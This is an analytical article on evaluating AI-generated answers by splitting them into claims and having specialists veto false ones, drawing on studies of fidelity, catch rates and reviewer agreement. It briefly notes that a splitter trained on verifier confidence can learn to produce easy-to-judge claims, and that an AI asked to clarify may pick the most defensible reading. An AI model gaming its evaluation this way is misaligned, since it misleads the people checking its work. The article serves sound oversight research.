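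Some claims omit only part of the information in a sentence. "A database table was locked for a while" follows from the report, so it passes the entailment test, but it is true even if the lock lasted 20 seconds. The database engineer would not veto it, so the false duration would go unreviewed. This is why Metropolitansky and Larson measure coverage by the pieces of information within each sentence. For example, a splitter might extract only that the American flag has "numerous stars and stripes" from a sentence saying that it has 50 stars and 13 stripes. That would count as a success if coverage were measured only by whether each sentence yielded a claim.

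It is often hard to tell in advance whether a claim has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the claim that John Smith supports government regulations, taken from a sentence about his remarks on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker who found that he opposes regulation in health care might call it false. A claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete, but only one court fits that description.

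One way to test whether a claim has enough context is to see whether adding more changes the verdict. A language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, the checker looks up evidence for each version separately, and the test compares the two results. Missing context does harm if it changes the verdict. It can also lead the checker to the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" was originally about an architect of immigration policy, but the checker might support it with an article about a man who designs buildings. An evaluator could run a similar test with people by giving the short version to one engineer and the full version to another in the same field.

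Lost links are harder to detect, because every remaining claim can be true. Metropolitansky and Larson found an example while checking how a language model had split sentences into pieces of information for the coverage test. According to the source, Google's policy of letting employees spend 20% of their time on their own projects had led to popular products such as Gmail. The model's list included the claims that the policy had led to popular products and that Gmail was a popular product, but not that the policy had led to Gmail.

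The model that checked coverage made a related mistake when it accepted "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical" as covering a statement that music can release dopamine. An automatic test can therefore approve a decomposition that has lost a connection stated in the original. Decompositions can lose attribution in the same way. One list turned Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed into a plain statement about light. In an outage report, "the log records a 60-second lock" and "the lock lasted 60 seconds" are different claims if the log could be wrong.

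### Measurements of fidelity

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitters, all using the same OpenAI model, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The answers contained 6,490 sentences on a wide range of topics. The table gives the number of claims tested for entailment, the share that passed, and the share of checkable pieces of information the claims covered.

| Method | Claims | Entailed | Checkable information covered |
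|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

A splitter can score well on entailment by extracting little. VeriScore has the highest entailment score but misses 44% of the checkable information. Claimify scores 99% on entailment with much better coverage, but it still misses about one in eight pieces of checkable information, which specialists would never see.

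A language model did the scoring. When the researchers labelled 80 claims themselves, 20 from each method, they disagreed with the model on five, and in three of those the model had passed a claim that the source didn't support. That is nearly 4% of the sample, more than the 1% failure rate reported for Claimify, so the true entailment figure could be a few points lower. The coverage scores leave out the ambiguous sentences that Claimify drops before its splitting stage. Ambiguous and malformed sentences together made up 9% of the total. An evaluator who cares about everything in an answer would have to count the ambiguous ones as losses.

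Every method was weaker at keeping context. With evidence from Google, adding the missing context changed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 13% of the other methods' claims. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a claim leads to different searches with and without the added context. For another 8% of Claimify's claims, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

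In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had a language model split answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains into claims. Two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 of the answers and judged 409 (99.8%) faithful to the answer. Thirteen claims (3.2%) were correct but needed the surrounding text to make sense, and the model left out three claims that the answers made.

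Because each answer had about 27 claims, even these low rates amount to more than one flaw per answer. The audit found 17 flaws in 15 answers, though most were probably as small as an unexplained "he" or "it". The researchers were also checking their own splitter, on answers that mostly list facts. Neither this audit nor the Claimify tests separately measured how often splitting loses the reasoning that connects one sentence to the next. That reasoning matters most in an explanation like the outage report.

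### Scoring, repairing and training decompositions

Checking every decomposition by hand would defeat much of the purpose, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to improve them. DecMetrics, which Huang proposed in 2025, scores claims for completeness and correctness with models that judge whether one text implies another. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, add repairs to the scoring. Their program checks for three problems:

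- a claim whose grammar suggests that it contains more than one statement
- a name, date or amount from the source that no claim mentions
- two claims that say nearly the same thing

It then splits the compound claim, restores the missing item, or deletes the duplicate. If problems remain, it prompts the language model once to fix its own output.

On 100 compound sentences in the style of social media, the rule-based repairs cut a small model's share of compound claims from 13.8% to 5.7%. However, the researchers acknowledge that they built those sentences with the same logic the repairs use. On 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the same repairs left that model's rate unchanged at 4.7%. Asking the language model to repair its own work restored nearly all the missing names and numbers for one model, but about 4% of such requests on the social-media sentences increased the share of compound claims.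 Tran and colleagues give the example of "The bridge collapsed", which a model might expand to say that the road was blocked as well. This would make the claim compound and add something the answer didn't say.

One of Tran and colleagues' examples resembles the outage report. They split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline". This split scores perfectly on atomicity and on preserving names and numbers, but they point out that the second claim lacks a time. The split also drops the "because", which was the point of the sentence. If the database had crashed but a faulty router had taken the website offline, both claims would still be true, and no specialist would have a reason to veto either.

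The grammar check could do worse damage to conditional statements. It treats any adverbial clause, including one that begins with "if" or "when", as a sign of a compound claim. Suppose a report contains the sentence "When a lock lasts over 30 seconds, the payment program resends requests." Splitting this at the comma gives "A lock lasts over 30 seconds" and "The payment program resends requests", neither of which follows from the original sentence. Tran and colleagues measure fidelity separately, by comparing the claims with a reference decomposition, but their program doesn't use that measure to decide whether to make a repair.

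Lu and colleagues train the splitter. In their method, dynamic decomposition, a small neural network repeatedly decides whether to split a claim further and is rewarded according to how much the verifier's confidence rises as a result. On claims from Perplexity's AI that contained two or four facts, accuracy was 12 percentage points higher on average than with existing splitters. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy mostly did not. For four-fact claims checked against retrieved passages, accuracy was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the other splitters.

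Lu and colleagues attribute this to a weak verifier checking harder claims. Whatever the reason, a splitter rewarded for confident judgments can learn to produce claims that are easy to judge rather than faithful. If the reward were engineers' confidence, a vague claim that some lock occurred might score higher than one that included the lock's length.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to prevent this by rewarding quality as well. Their splitter is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reasons in steps. Before extracting claims, it lists the relations they must preserve, such as cause, attribution, time order and negation. The researchers first trained it on examples from a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct formatting, for leading the verifier to the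 right verdict, and for meeting a checklist that includes keeping all necessary qualifiers and adding nothing.

The verdicts were scored by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives rare types of verdict the same weight as common ones. Across six test settings, the trained splitter averaged 71.8%, compared with 69.2% for the same model without that training and 65.5% for FActScore's method. A model with 70 billion parameters reached 71.3% without special training, so the trained splitter's main advantage is lower cost.

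The reward for quality was necessary. When Magomere and colleagues trained the model without the larger model's examples or the checklist, it made fewer and coarser claims, and its score on a set of general-knowledge answers fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. Coarse claims can hide errors. In the team's tests, dynamic decomposition produced an average of fewer than two claims per text. With it, the verifier recognised 94% of supported long Copilot answers but only 8% of unsupported ones.

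Three of the researchers also rated claims from 25 answers without knowing which method had produced them, and their own splitter did well on all five criteria. None of the criteria specifically measured whether links were preserved, so it is unclear how well the step that lists the links works.

### Judging whole sentences instead

The surest way to avoid distorting an answer is to keep its existing sentences whole, so that a specialist sees exactly what the system wrote. Research on automatic fact-checking gives some support for not splitting. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, cite earlier work that found splitting unnecessary and other studies that found its value depended on the method. They suspected that the results conflicted because the studies differed in the evidence given for each part and in how reliably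 the parts were judged.

One test of this used 399 complex rumours that had circulated on Twitter during five news events. A language model split them into 1,169 parts using FActScore's method. Annotators then marked each part as true, false or unverified and identified the passages from news articles that showed this. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. It received either just the unsplit rumour or the rumour and its parts, with different kinds of evidence and labels.

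| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Unsplit rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with matched evidence and correct labels | 0.627 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated for each, and correct labels | 0.587 |
| Parts with matched evidence and no labels | 0.549 |
| Parts with matched evidence and the model's own labels | 0.596 |
| Parts with repeated evidence and the model's own labels | 0.434 |

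Splitting clearly helped only when each part came with its own evidence and a correct label. With repeated evidence and correct labels, the gain in macro-F1 was small enough to be due to chance. With repeated evidence and the model's own labels, splitting seriously hurt performance. When Akhter and colleagues gave the model the parts with repeated evidence and no labels, its score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on one other collection of claims and hardly changed on another. The experiments on whole claims used only one model, so the size of these effects may differ for other models. The best result is an upper bound, since correct labels for the parts reveal much of the answer.

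Specialists meet one of the two conditions almost automatically, because each claim goes to somebody with evidence about it. The database engineer has the database logs, and the network engineer has the traffic records. This division of labour does not guarantee that their judgments are reliable enough.

Smaller units also seem easier to judge consistently. Bouchard and colleagues had two language models grade the same material as correct or incorrect. The models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. Bouchard and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence may contain both correct and incorrect claims, so the grader has to decide how much error is acceptable. These figures from language models may not carry over to specialists.

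For vetoes, the main argument for splitting is that no single engineer knows all the fields in the outage report. But the objection applies to sentences that stay within one field. "A database table was locked for 60 seconds" can go to the database engineer exactly as the system wrote it. The evidence favours splitting a sentence only where it crosses fields or where a specialist might reject one part and accept another, and otherwise keeping the system's wording.

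### How claim size changes the score

Even when the decomposition is faithful, the score depends on how many claims the splitter produces. Suppose the lock in the outage report lasted 20 seconds instead of 60, claims 2 and 3 are true, and the engineers judge all three claims correctly. Two of the three claims stand, for a score of 67%.

Now suppose the splitter turns claim 1 into three claims: the lock lasted 60 seconds, the table was unavailable for a minute, and the lock outlasted the 30-second threshold. All three are false for the same reason, so one error counts three times and only two of the five claims stand (40%). Another splitter might turn claim 1 into four claims: the company has a database, the database contains tables, one of the tables was locked, and the lock lasted 60 seconds. Only the last is false, so five of the six claims stand (83%), even though the report and its single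 error are the same in every case.

Magomere and colleagues found that FActScore's method produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, compared with 8.1 for their own. Their raters scored FActScore's method close to zero for uniqueness because so many of its claims overlapped, and some claims were as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Lu and colleagues cite research showing that trivial claims easily inflate accuracy scores. Extra claims also take up specialists' time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* reports a cost of $7.50 per claim. At that rate, checking 22.9 claims would cost about $172, and checking 8.1 would cost about $61.

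Judging whole sentences instead of claims changes the accuracy figure. In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, 72% of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct, but only 46% of the sentences were. Part of the gap comes from subjective statements, which the researchers left out of the claim figure but not the sentence figure. Most of it probably arises because there were about five claims to a sentence, and one false claim can make the whole sentence wrong. If errors were independent, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be free of them. The actual 46% suggests that false claims tend to occur together, as they would if several repeated or depended on the same mistake.

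The percentage of claims left standing therefore means little unless readers know how the answer was split. Evaluators comparing two systems should at least use the same splitter for both and remove duplicate claims. A similarity check like the one in CREDENCE would probably flag "the table was unavailable for a minute" as a duplicate, but it could easily miss "the lock outlasted the 30-second threshold", which repeats the same mistake in different words and with a different number.

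## What a specialist's veto shows, and what silence shows

An engineer who receives a claim from the outage report can veto it or leave it alone, and leaving it alone can mean several things. Claim 2, that a lock of over 30 seconds makes the payment program resend requests, might come back without a veto for any of four reasons:

| Response | What the payments engineer did |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Opened the program's settings and found the 30-second limit. |
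| No fault found | Compared the claim with what the team knows about the program and saw nothing wrong. |
| Outside my field | Works on refunds and doesn't know when the program resends requests. |
| Not examined | Ran out of time and clicked through the last few claims. |

A confirmation is an ordinary label. "No fault found" makes claim 2 a standing claim, and the last two responses leave it unjudged, even though an engineer received it. If the evaluator offers only a veto button, all four responses look the same. Adding three more buttons would preserve most of the distinctions, although someone who hasn't read a claim is unlikely to press "not examined".

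Specialists also need to know how wrong a claim must be before they veto it. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, had three pharmacists check an AI's advice to a woman who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. The pharmacists could mark each claim as true, mostly true, mostly false, false or uncertain, and they rated 13 of the 16 claims true and three mostly true. They objected that the advice understated the importance of folic acid and in one place suggested waiting for a positive test before stopping the drug. If they could only have vetoed each claim or let it stand, they would have had to reject statements that were mostly right or accept unsafe advice.

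### Sending claims to the right specialist

In the multiple-choice protocol of Yin and colleagues, every option belongs to one specialist from the start. Claims have no such owner, so a person or a program has to route each one to a specialist. For example, a program that routes by keyword might send claim 2 to the database engineer because it contains the word "lock", but the engineer knows about locks and not about the payment program's time limits. It is safer to ask what evidence would settle the claim and who has it.

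If the database engineer replies that claim 2 is outside the field, sending it to the wrong specialist wastes a few minutes. If the engineer lets the claim stand, the evaluator will believe that somebody competent has examined it. If the engineer vetoes it because it sounds unfamiliar, the veto may remove a true claim. The evaluator will notice that the claim went to the wrong specialist only if the engineer says so.

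Some claims could plausibly go to either of two specialists, who would judge them differently. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-written hospital summaries, describes a sentence that listed several tests and several illnesses the tests had not found. The splitter turned part of it into the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no evidence of an infection around the eyes. A cardiologist should veto this claim because a heart ultrasound can't show such an infection, but an eye specialist who knew the patient had no such infection might let it stand.

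Fields can also be narrower than they look. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of long research reports written by AI systems, includes a pilot in which annotators checked reports close to their own specialty. Annotators who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and less accurate on reports about language models that look up documents, and vice versa. Those who had recently changed topics also had trouble. A second annotator from slightly outside the field often deferred to the first, so the two agreed more often but were not more accurate.

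### Catch rates and false-veto rates

A specialist's catch rate, s, is the share of false claims that the specialist vetoes, and the false-veto rate, f, is the share of true claims that the specialist vetoes. These two rates and p, the probability that a claim is true before anyone examines it, determine how much we can trust a claim that the specialist doesn't veto.

A claim can stand in two ways. It may be true and escape a mistaken veto, which has probability p(1 − f), or it may be false and escape detection, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − s). The probability that a standing claim is true is the first divided by the sum of both:

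P(true | standing) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)].

Suppose that 90% of a system's claims are true, and that the specialist vetoes 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Among 1,000 claims, 900 are true and 100 are false. The specialist vetoes 45 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, leaving 895, of which 855 are true. When the specialist examines a claim and doesn't veto it, the probability that it is true therefore rises only from 0.90 to 855/895, or about 0.955.

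With the same numbers, only 60 of the 105 vetoes (57%) fall on false claims. The specialist wrongly vetoes only one true claim in twenty, but there are nine times as many true claims as false ones, so these mistakes account for the other 45 vetoes. A veto is still much stronger evidence than its absence, since it lowers the probability that a claim is true from 0.90 to 0.43. The table shows how the results change, with f at 0.05 throughout.

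| True beforehand (p) | Catch rate (s) | True if standing | True if vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.955 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the specialist vetoes true and false claims equally often, so neither a veto nor silence gives any information about whether a claim is true. The fourth row is closer to the situation elimination labels are meant for, where the system is often wrong and the specialist is far from perfect. In that row, vetoes are very reliable, but three in ten of the claims left standing are false.

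Counting unexamined claims as standing weakens the evidence further. If the specialist in the running example examined only half of the claims, the probability that a claim without a veto is true would be 0.926. That figure averages examined claims, at 0.955, and unexamined claims, still at 0.90. An evaluator can keep the two groups apart by recording which claims the specialist examined.

An evaluator can measure s and f only on claims whose truth is already known, for instance by planting such claims among the system's own. For the database engineer, these might be true and false statements about locks in earlier outages. The estimates are rough unless there are many planted claims: with 50 false ones and a true catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as the system's own, because the catch rate on obvious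 errors is a poor guide to the rate on subtle ones.

### Whether rejecting is easier than confirming

Yin and colleagues assume that specialists can "readily certify" that some options are wrong, but their experiments involved no specialists and so didn't test this. Their paper lists biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields as problems for later work.

A statement with several parts should be easier to reject than to confirm, since one false part is enough to reject it. A claim that some database table was locked is easier to confirm, because one log entry is enough, whereas rejecting it means checking every table. For a claim about one precise quantity, such as the 60 seconds in claim 1, the engineer needs the same log entry to confirm it or reject it.

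The size of the error also affects how easily a specialist can veto a claim. In the cardiologist example, a wrong option may belong to a different part of the body. A false claim in an AI system's report is more likely to be a plausible statement with one wrong detail, and finding that detail may take as much work as confirming the whole claim.

Evidence from people who produced elimination labels is mixed. *Candidate Labeling for Crowd Learning* (2018) cites earlier evidence that crowdworkers answer faster when they can tick several labels than when they must choose one. This supports the idea that partial answers take less effort, but the evidence is only about speed, not accuracy.

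For the CLImage datasets, Wang and colleagues showed crowdworkers an image with four randomly drawn labels and asked them to choose any label that was wrong. Workers mistakenly eliminated the true class 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, but blind choice would do so only 10% of the time with ten classes and 5% with twenty. Measured against chance, people did worse at eliminating a wrong class than at choosing the right one. On one ten-class dataset, workers made 61% fewer errors than blind choice would, while workers in a comparable project who had to name the right class made 80% fewer. With twenty classes, the figures were 44% and 73%.

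Workers could make a mistake only when the true class was among the four labels, which happened in 40% of the draws with ten classes and 20% with twenty. Dividing the error rates by these shares shows that in those draws, workers eliminated the true class 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for blind choice. Carelessness probably explains some of these errors, since the pay was three cents for ten images. The best classifier trained on the ten-class human labels reached 38% accuracy, compared with 64% for the best one trained on error-free labels from a computer. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wrong labels.

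The workers also favoured the easiest rejections. They tended to rule out vehicles for pictures of animals and animals for pictures of vehicles. In another dataset, they preferred to rule out familiar things such as "pizza" and "torch" over "cardigan" and "alp". Engineers who could choose which claims to comment on might do the same, which is another reason to draw the claims at random.

None of these workers were specialists. The more recent *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* also used no specialists, relying on AI models to rule out labels. It only suggests that rejecting a label may be easier than choosing one, using the example of somebody who is sure that a tomato is not an animal but unsure whether it is a fruit or a vegetable.

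### How many false claims specialists catch

The DeepFact study tested specialists directly on claims in their own fields. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had to have published as a first author and reviewed papers in the field. The researchers chose current students because professors in the pilot had often been less familiar with fine details.

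Each specialist wrote six research questions on topics they had published on. Three AI research systems answered with long reports, and the specialist chose the one from each system that they felt most confident checking. Specialists earned about $30 an hour on average, and the full amount depended on passing hidden tests. The final test set had 621 sentences from 15 reports, which would represent only five specialists at three reports each.

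The hidden tests were 143 planted sentences, 23 true and 120 false. The true ones were narrow statements that the researchers could check against a cited source. They made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports. In one, they swapped two citations, so that each finding was credited to the wrong paper. In another, they changed the share of bacterial cells that carried a certain kind of gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one factor in language students' listening scores to the primary factor. When the researchers later revealed the planted sentences, the specialists agreed with 142 of the 143 intended answers (99.3%).

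Working without AI assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the planted sentences correctly (87 of 143), although they reported high confidence. Calling every planted sentence false would have scored 84%, but the specialists could not have known that most were false.

Huang and colleagues don't report how the 87 correct judgments divide between true and false sentences, but the totals limit how many false sentences the specialists could have caught. If they judged all 23 true sentences correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they vetoed every true sentence, which is implausible, they caught 87, or 73%. If they judged at least half of the true sentences correctly, they caught at most 63% of the false ones. The catch rate of 60% in the running example is therefore realistic for this kind of material, and perhaps slightly generous.

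Even that may overstate how often the specialists would have vetoed a sentence. They could mark a sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradicted, and Huang and colleagues count the last two together when they score automatic checkers. If they scored the specialists the same way, some of the catches were sentences the specialists had only marked as inconclusive.

The catch rate applies to subtle errors that the researchers designed to be realistic. Specialists might do better on errors that AI systems make, or worse if those are harder to recognise. The specialists judged whole sentences, often with several parts, but they knew the subject well and had the full report in front of them. The network engineers in the outage example might catch more, because checking claim 3 against traffic records is easier than searching the scientific literature.

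### Auditing an AI system's reasons

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists revisit their judgments with help from AI checkers. In each of three rounds, a checker produced a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons. When the verdict differed from the current judgment, the specialist compared the two and changed the judgment only if the checker's case was stronger. The specialists knew that both they and the checker had made mistakes, but not how accurate the checker was. The checkers improved from round to round. The specialists judged 60.8% of the planted sentences correctly before the first round, 80.4% after it, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

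The researchers give a breakdown of the first round in percentages, which correspond to these numbers of planted sentences:

| Specialist before | AI checker | Specialist after | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The checker corrected the specialists on 32 sentences. On the 23 sentences where a specialist was right and the checker was wrong, the specialist kept the right answer on 19 and was misled on four. The checker alone was right on 104 sentences (73%), compared with 61% for the specialists alone and 80% for the specialists after the audit. So the specialists improved on the checker's accuracy, but they never corrected their answer when both were wrong.

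After the third round, they were right on 130 of the 143 planted sentences. By the same reasoning as before, they caught at least 107 of the 120 false ones, or 89%. In the running example, raising the catch rate from 60% to 89% would increase the probability that a standing claim is true from 0.955 to 0.987.

The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons, because the specialists saw the same sentences four times and no comparison group simply reread them. The result also depends on the AI checker making different mistakes from the system under evaluation. If both relied on the same faulty source, the checker would support the error and the specialist would have less reason to question it.

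The extra rounds took fairly little expert time. The study used more than 400 hours of it in total, including work by the researchers' own annotators. On the test set, the first unaided pass accounted for 65.5% of the time. Each round then had fewer disagreements, so the number of claims that needed expert work fell from 621 to 361, 247 and 182.

### Agreement between specialists

Most studies don't have planted claims, so they report how often specialists agree with one another. Chung and colleagues took summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients, some written by clinicians and some by a language model, and split them into 13,290 statements, some of them whole sentences and others smaller claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 checked each statement against the patient's record. They marked it "supported", "not supported" if the record contradicted it or supported only part of it,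 or "not addressed" if the record didn't mention it. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgment.

The clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences in the AI-written summaries. Language models also agreed more often on claims than on sentences in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. For the human-written summaries, the clinicians' agreement was lower, at 73.3% for claims and 66.6% for sentences. The clinicians who wrote those summaries had sources that were missing from the records, such as conversations with the patient.

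Clinicians can agree on most claims and still miss many errors. Two specialists with the rates from the running example, who each miss 40% of false claims and make independent mistakes, would agree on 87% of all claims. This is close to the clinicians' agreement rate, because most claims are true and both specialists let them stand.

Agreement among the three clinicians was 88.7% on AI-written claims that at least one of them marked "supported", but only 34.0% on claims that at least one marked "not supported". Three clinicians form three pairs, and when one disagrees with the other two, only one pair agrees, or 33%. The 34.0% figure is close to this, so the clinicians seldom rejected a claim unanimously.

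Part of this gap comes from how the claims are grouped. The first group includes every claim that everybody accepted, while a single mistaken rejection puts a true claim in the second group. With the running rates, agreement in the second group would be about 40%. If specialists caught 95% of false claims instead of 60%, agreement there would be about 58%. The actual figure of 34% suggests that clinicians often missed unsupported claims, often rejected supported ones, or both. Either would count against the idea that specialists can reject claims easily and reliably. The comparison is approximate because the clinicians had three labels and the calculation assumes two.

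Chung and colleagues also tested an automatic checker, VeriFact. On AI-written summaries, it matched the final labels on up to 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. They conclude from such figures that VeriFact does at least as well as an average clinician, but the comparison is uneven. The final labels came from a majority vote, with further discussion where all three clinicians differed, so they contain fewer individual mistakes than one clinician's labels. If there were only two possible labels and clinicians made mistakes independently, two clinicians who agreed on 88.5% of claims would each be right about 94% of the time. The average clinician would then be more accurate than VeriFact on claims and about as accurate on sentences.

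### Errors that reviewers leave standing

In several medical studies, errors remained after review by competent people. *VeriFact* and *DeepFact* required reviewers to give a verdict on each statement. In ordinary practice, reviewers read or edit a whole text, and whatever they leave unchanged counts as acceptable.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a trial in which six physicians wrote notes using AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One passage is too little to estimate a catch rate, but it illustrates that the strength of silence as evidence depends on the reviewer.

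In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries drafted by either physicians or a language model. Senior physicians then rated the edited versions, and scored the ones that began as AI drafts about one point worse on a ten-point scale for false or unsupported statements. Most of these errors were minor, often involving awkward wording or the order of events, but the residents had not removed them while editing.

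Published medical guidelines go through much more review, yet *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that AI models found errors in recent cancer guidelines that human reviewers had missed. The errors included mathematically invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumour stages. The models found such errors only when instructed to look for them. When asked to update the guidelines, they tended to copy existing mistakes, such as an invalid clinical trial identifier. Human reviewers may also let mistakes through when asked to approve a text rather than look for errors in it.

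*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* notes that some wrong answers contained tangential background or speculation, which obscured the main error and made it harder to check. Splitting an answer into claims should help, because the specialist sees each statement by itself, but a long list creates a different problem. In the DeepFact pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and became less accurate as the session went on. If every payments engineer received the claims in the order of the report, the later claims would get the least attention. Shuffling the order for each specialist would spread the lapses more evenly across claims, and shorter lists would reduce them.

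### Asking for a reason

Asking for a reason can reveal whether somebody examined a claim. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowdworkers labelled examples and had to give their confidence and a short explanation. The researchers reviewed each submission by hand and rejected 1,163 of 2,363 (49.2%), often because the explanation was meaningless or copied. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, and the rejected ones appear to have taken well under two. Without the explanations, many of the careless labels would have been hard to distinguish from the rest. Specialists who care about the subject should be more careful, but asking for reasons would also reveal an engineer who clicked through a list.

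Recording the reason for a veto also lets other people review it later. Huang and colleagues compared one of their AI checkers with SciFact, a collection of scientific claims whose labels come with evidence. The checker disagreed with 29 of the 188 labels tested. In 12 of these cases, the label's own evidence didn't support it. For example, one label accepted the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the evidence showed only that common variants of the gene had no convincing link to the disease. The same evidence suggested that a rarer variant carried a higher risk.

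In a second collection, ExpertQA, experts judged 30 of the disputed claims again without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the AI checker on 28. Huang and colleagues still regard many of the disputes as hard to settle, because nobody recorded the original experts' reasons.

These comparisons show that reasons make mistakes easier to find afterwards, but not that requiring a reason leads people to make fewer mistakes. The DeepFact rounds don't settle this either, because the specialists began writing their own reasons for changes in the second round, when they also received a better checker.

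Requiring evidence would probably make specialists more cautious. Suppose that in the running example it lowered the false-veto rate from 5% to 1%, but also lowered the catch rate from 60% to 50%, because specialists kept some correct suspicions to themselves. The share of vetoes that fall on false claims would rise from 57% to 85%, but the probability that a standing claim is true would fall slightly, from 0.955 to 0.947. An evaluator who mainly needs reliable vetoes should therefore ask for evidence. One who mainly wants to catch errors might also accept a suspicion, as long as the specialist marks it as one and somebody follows it up.

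If only vetoes need a reason, letting a claim stand is the easiest response, and a tired engineer will do it more often. The evaluator can reduce this temptation by also asking for a short note on each standing claim, such as which log or setting the engineer looked at. Either "checked the program's settings" or "sounds right to me" would explain why the engineer didn't veto claim 2, but only the first shows that the engineer checked the 30-second limit.

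## Claims that no specialist can judge

Claims 4 and 5 of the outage report, which give the cause and the remedy, still have no specialist to judge them. If a claim is unjudged only because an engineer ran out of time, a colleague can judge it. Other claims stay unjudged even after competent people have read them, for one of six reasons. Apart from claim 5, the examples in the table are new and might appear in a longer report.

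| Why nobody can judge it | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No checkable content | "The payment program has an inelegant design." | Rewriting, if there is a fact behind the opinion |
| Several possible readings | "The limit was 30 seconds." (The report mentions two limits.) | Rewriting |
| No evidence or method | Claim 5: "A 10-second limit would have prevented it." | An experiment |
| Spans two fields | "The payment program resent requests faster than the link could carry them." | A joint panel |
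| Specialists disagree | "The resent requests slowed the link, not a failing router." | Sharing evidence, or finding more |
| Too costly to check | "No earlier outage followed this pattern." | More time or money |

### What would make each kind judgeable

A statement with no checkable content gives a specialist nothing to veto. In the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues found several types of these in AI research reports, including headings, plans, research questions, opinions and speculation about future impact. They also marked "China's Olympic success has been remarkable since 1980s" as unverifiable because the word "remarkable" is subjective, although the medal tables show strong results. A splitter could turn this into a claim about medal tables, but the specialist would then be judging a claim that wasn't in the AI's answer.

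*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a more generous test from an earlier benchmark, FactBench. A comparison such as "more suitable" counts as verifiable if it rests on something objective, such as economics or physics. A hypothetical statement also counts if it spells out its condition, so claim 5 would probably pass. However, the test covers only a claim's wording, and claim 5 is clearly worded even though nobody has evidence for it.

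Claims with several readings are easier to handle. "Lawson was first established in 1975", from another benchmark that Huang and colleagues re-examined, is correct for the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store founded in 1939. Claimify drops such sentences when the context doesn't settle the meaning. An evaluator could instead show the specialist every plausible reading. If the claim is false on all of them, the specialist can veto it without knowing which was intended, and if the specialist finds no fault with any of them, it can stand. Only a claim that is false on some readings but not others needs rewriting. Asking the system to clarify such a claim is risky, because it may give whichever reading is easiest to defend.

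Claim 5 needs an experiment. The engineers could replay the outage on a test copy of the service with a 10-second limit in place. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that checks scientific papers in a similar way, by running their code. A completed run counts as evidence only if it used the same data, measure and model as the claim. By the same standard, the replay would have to reproduce the original traffic, the lock and the rule for resending requests. If the company didn't keep its traffic records, the replay may be impossible, which would leave the claim unjudged.

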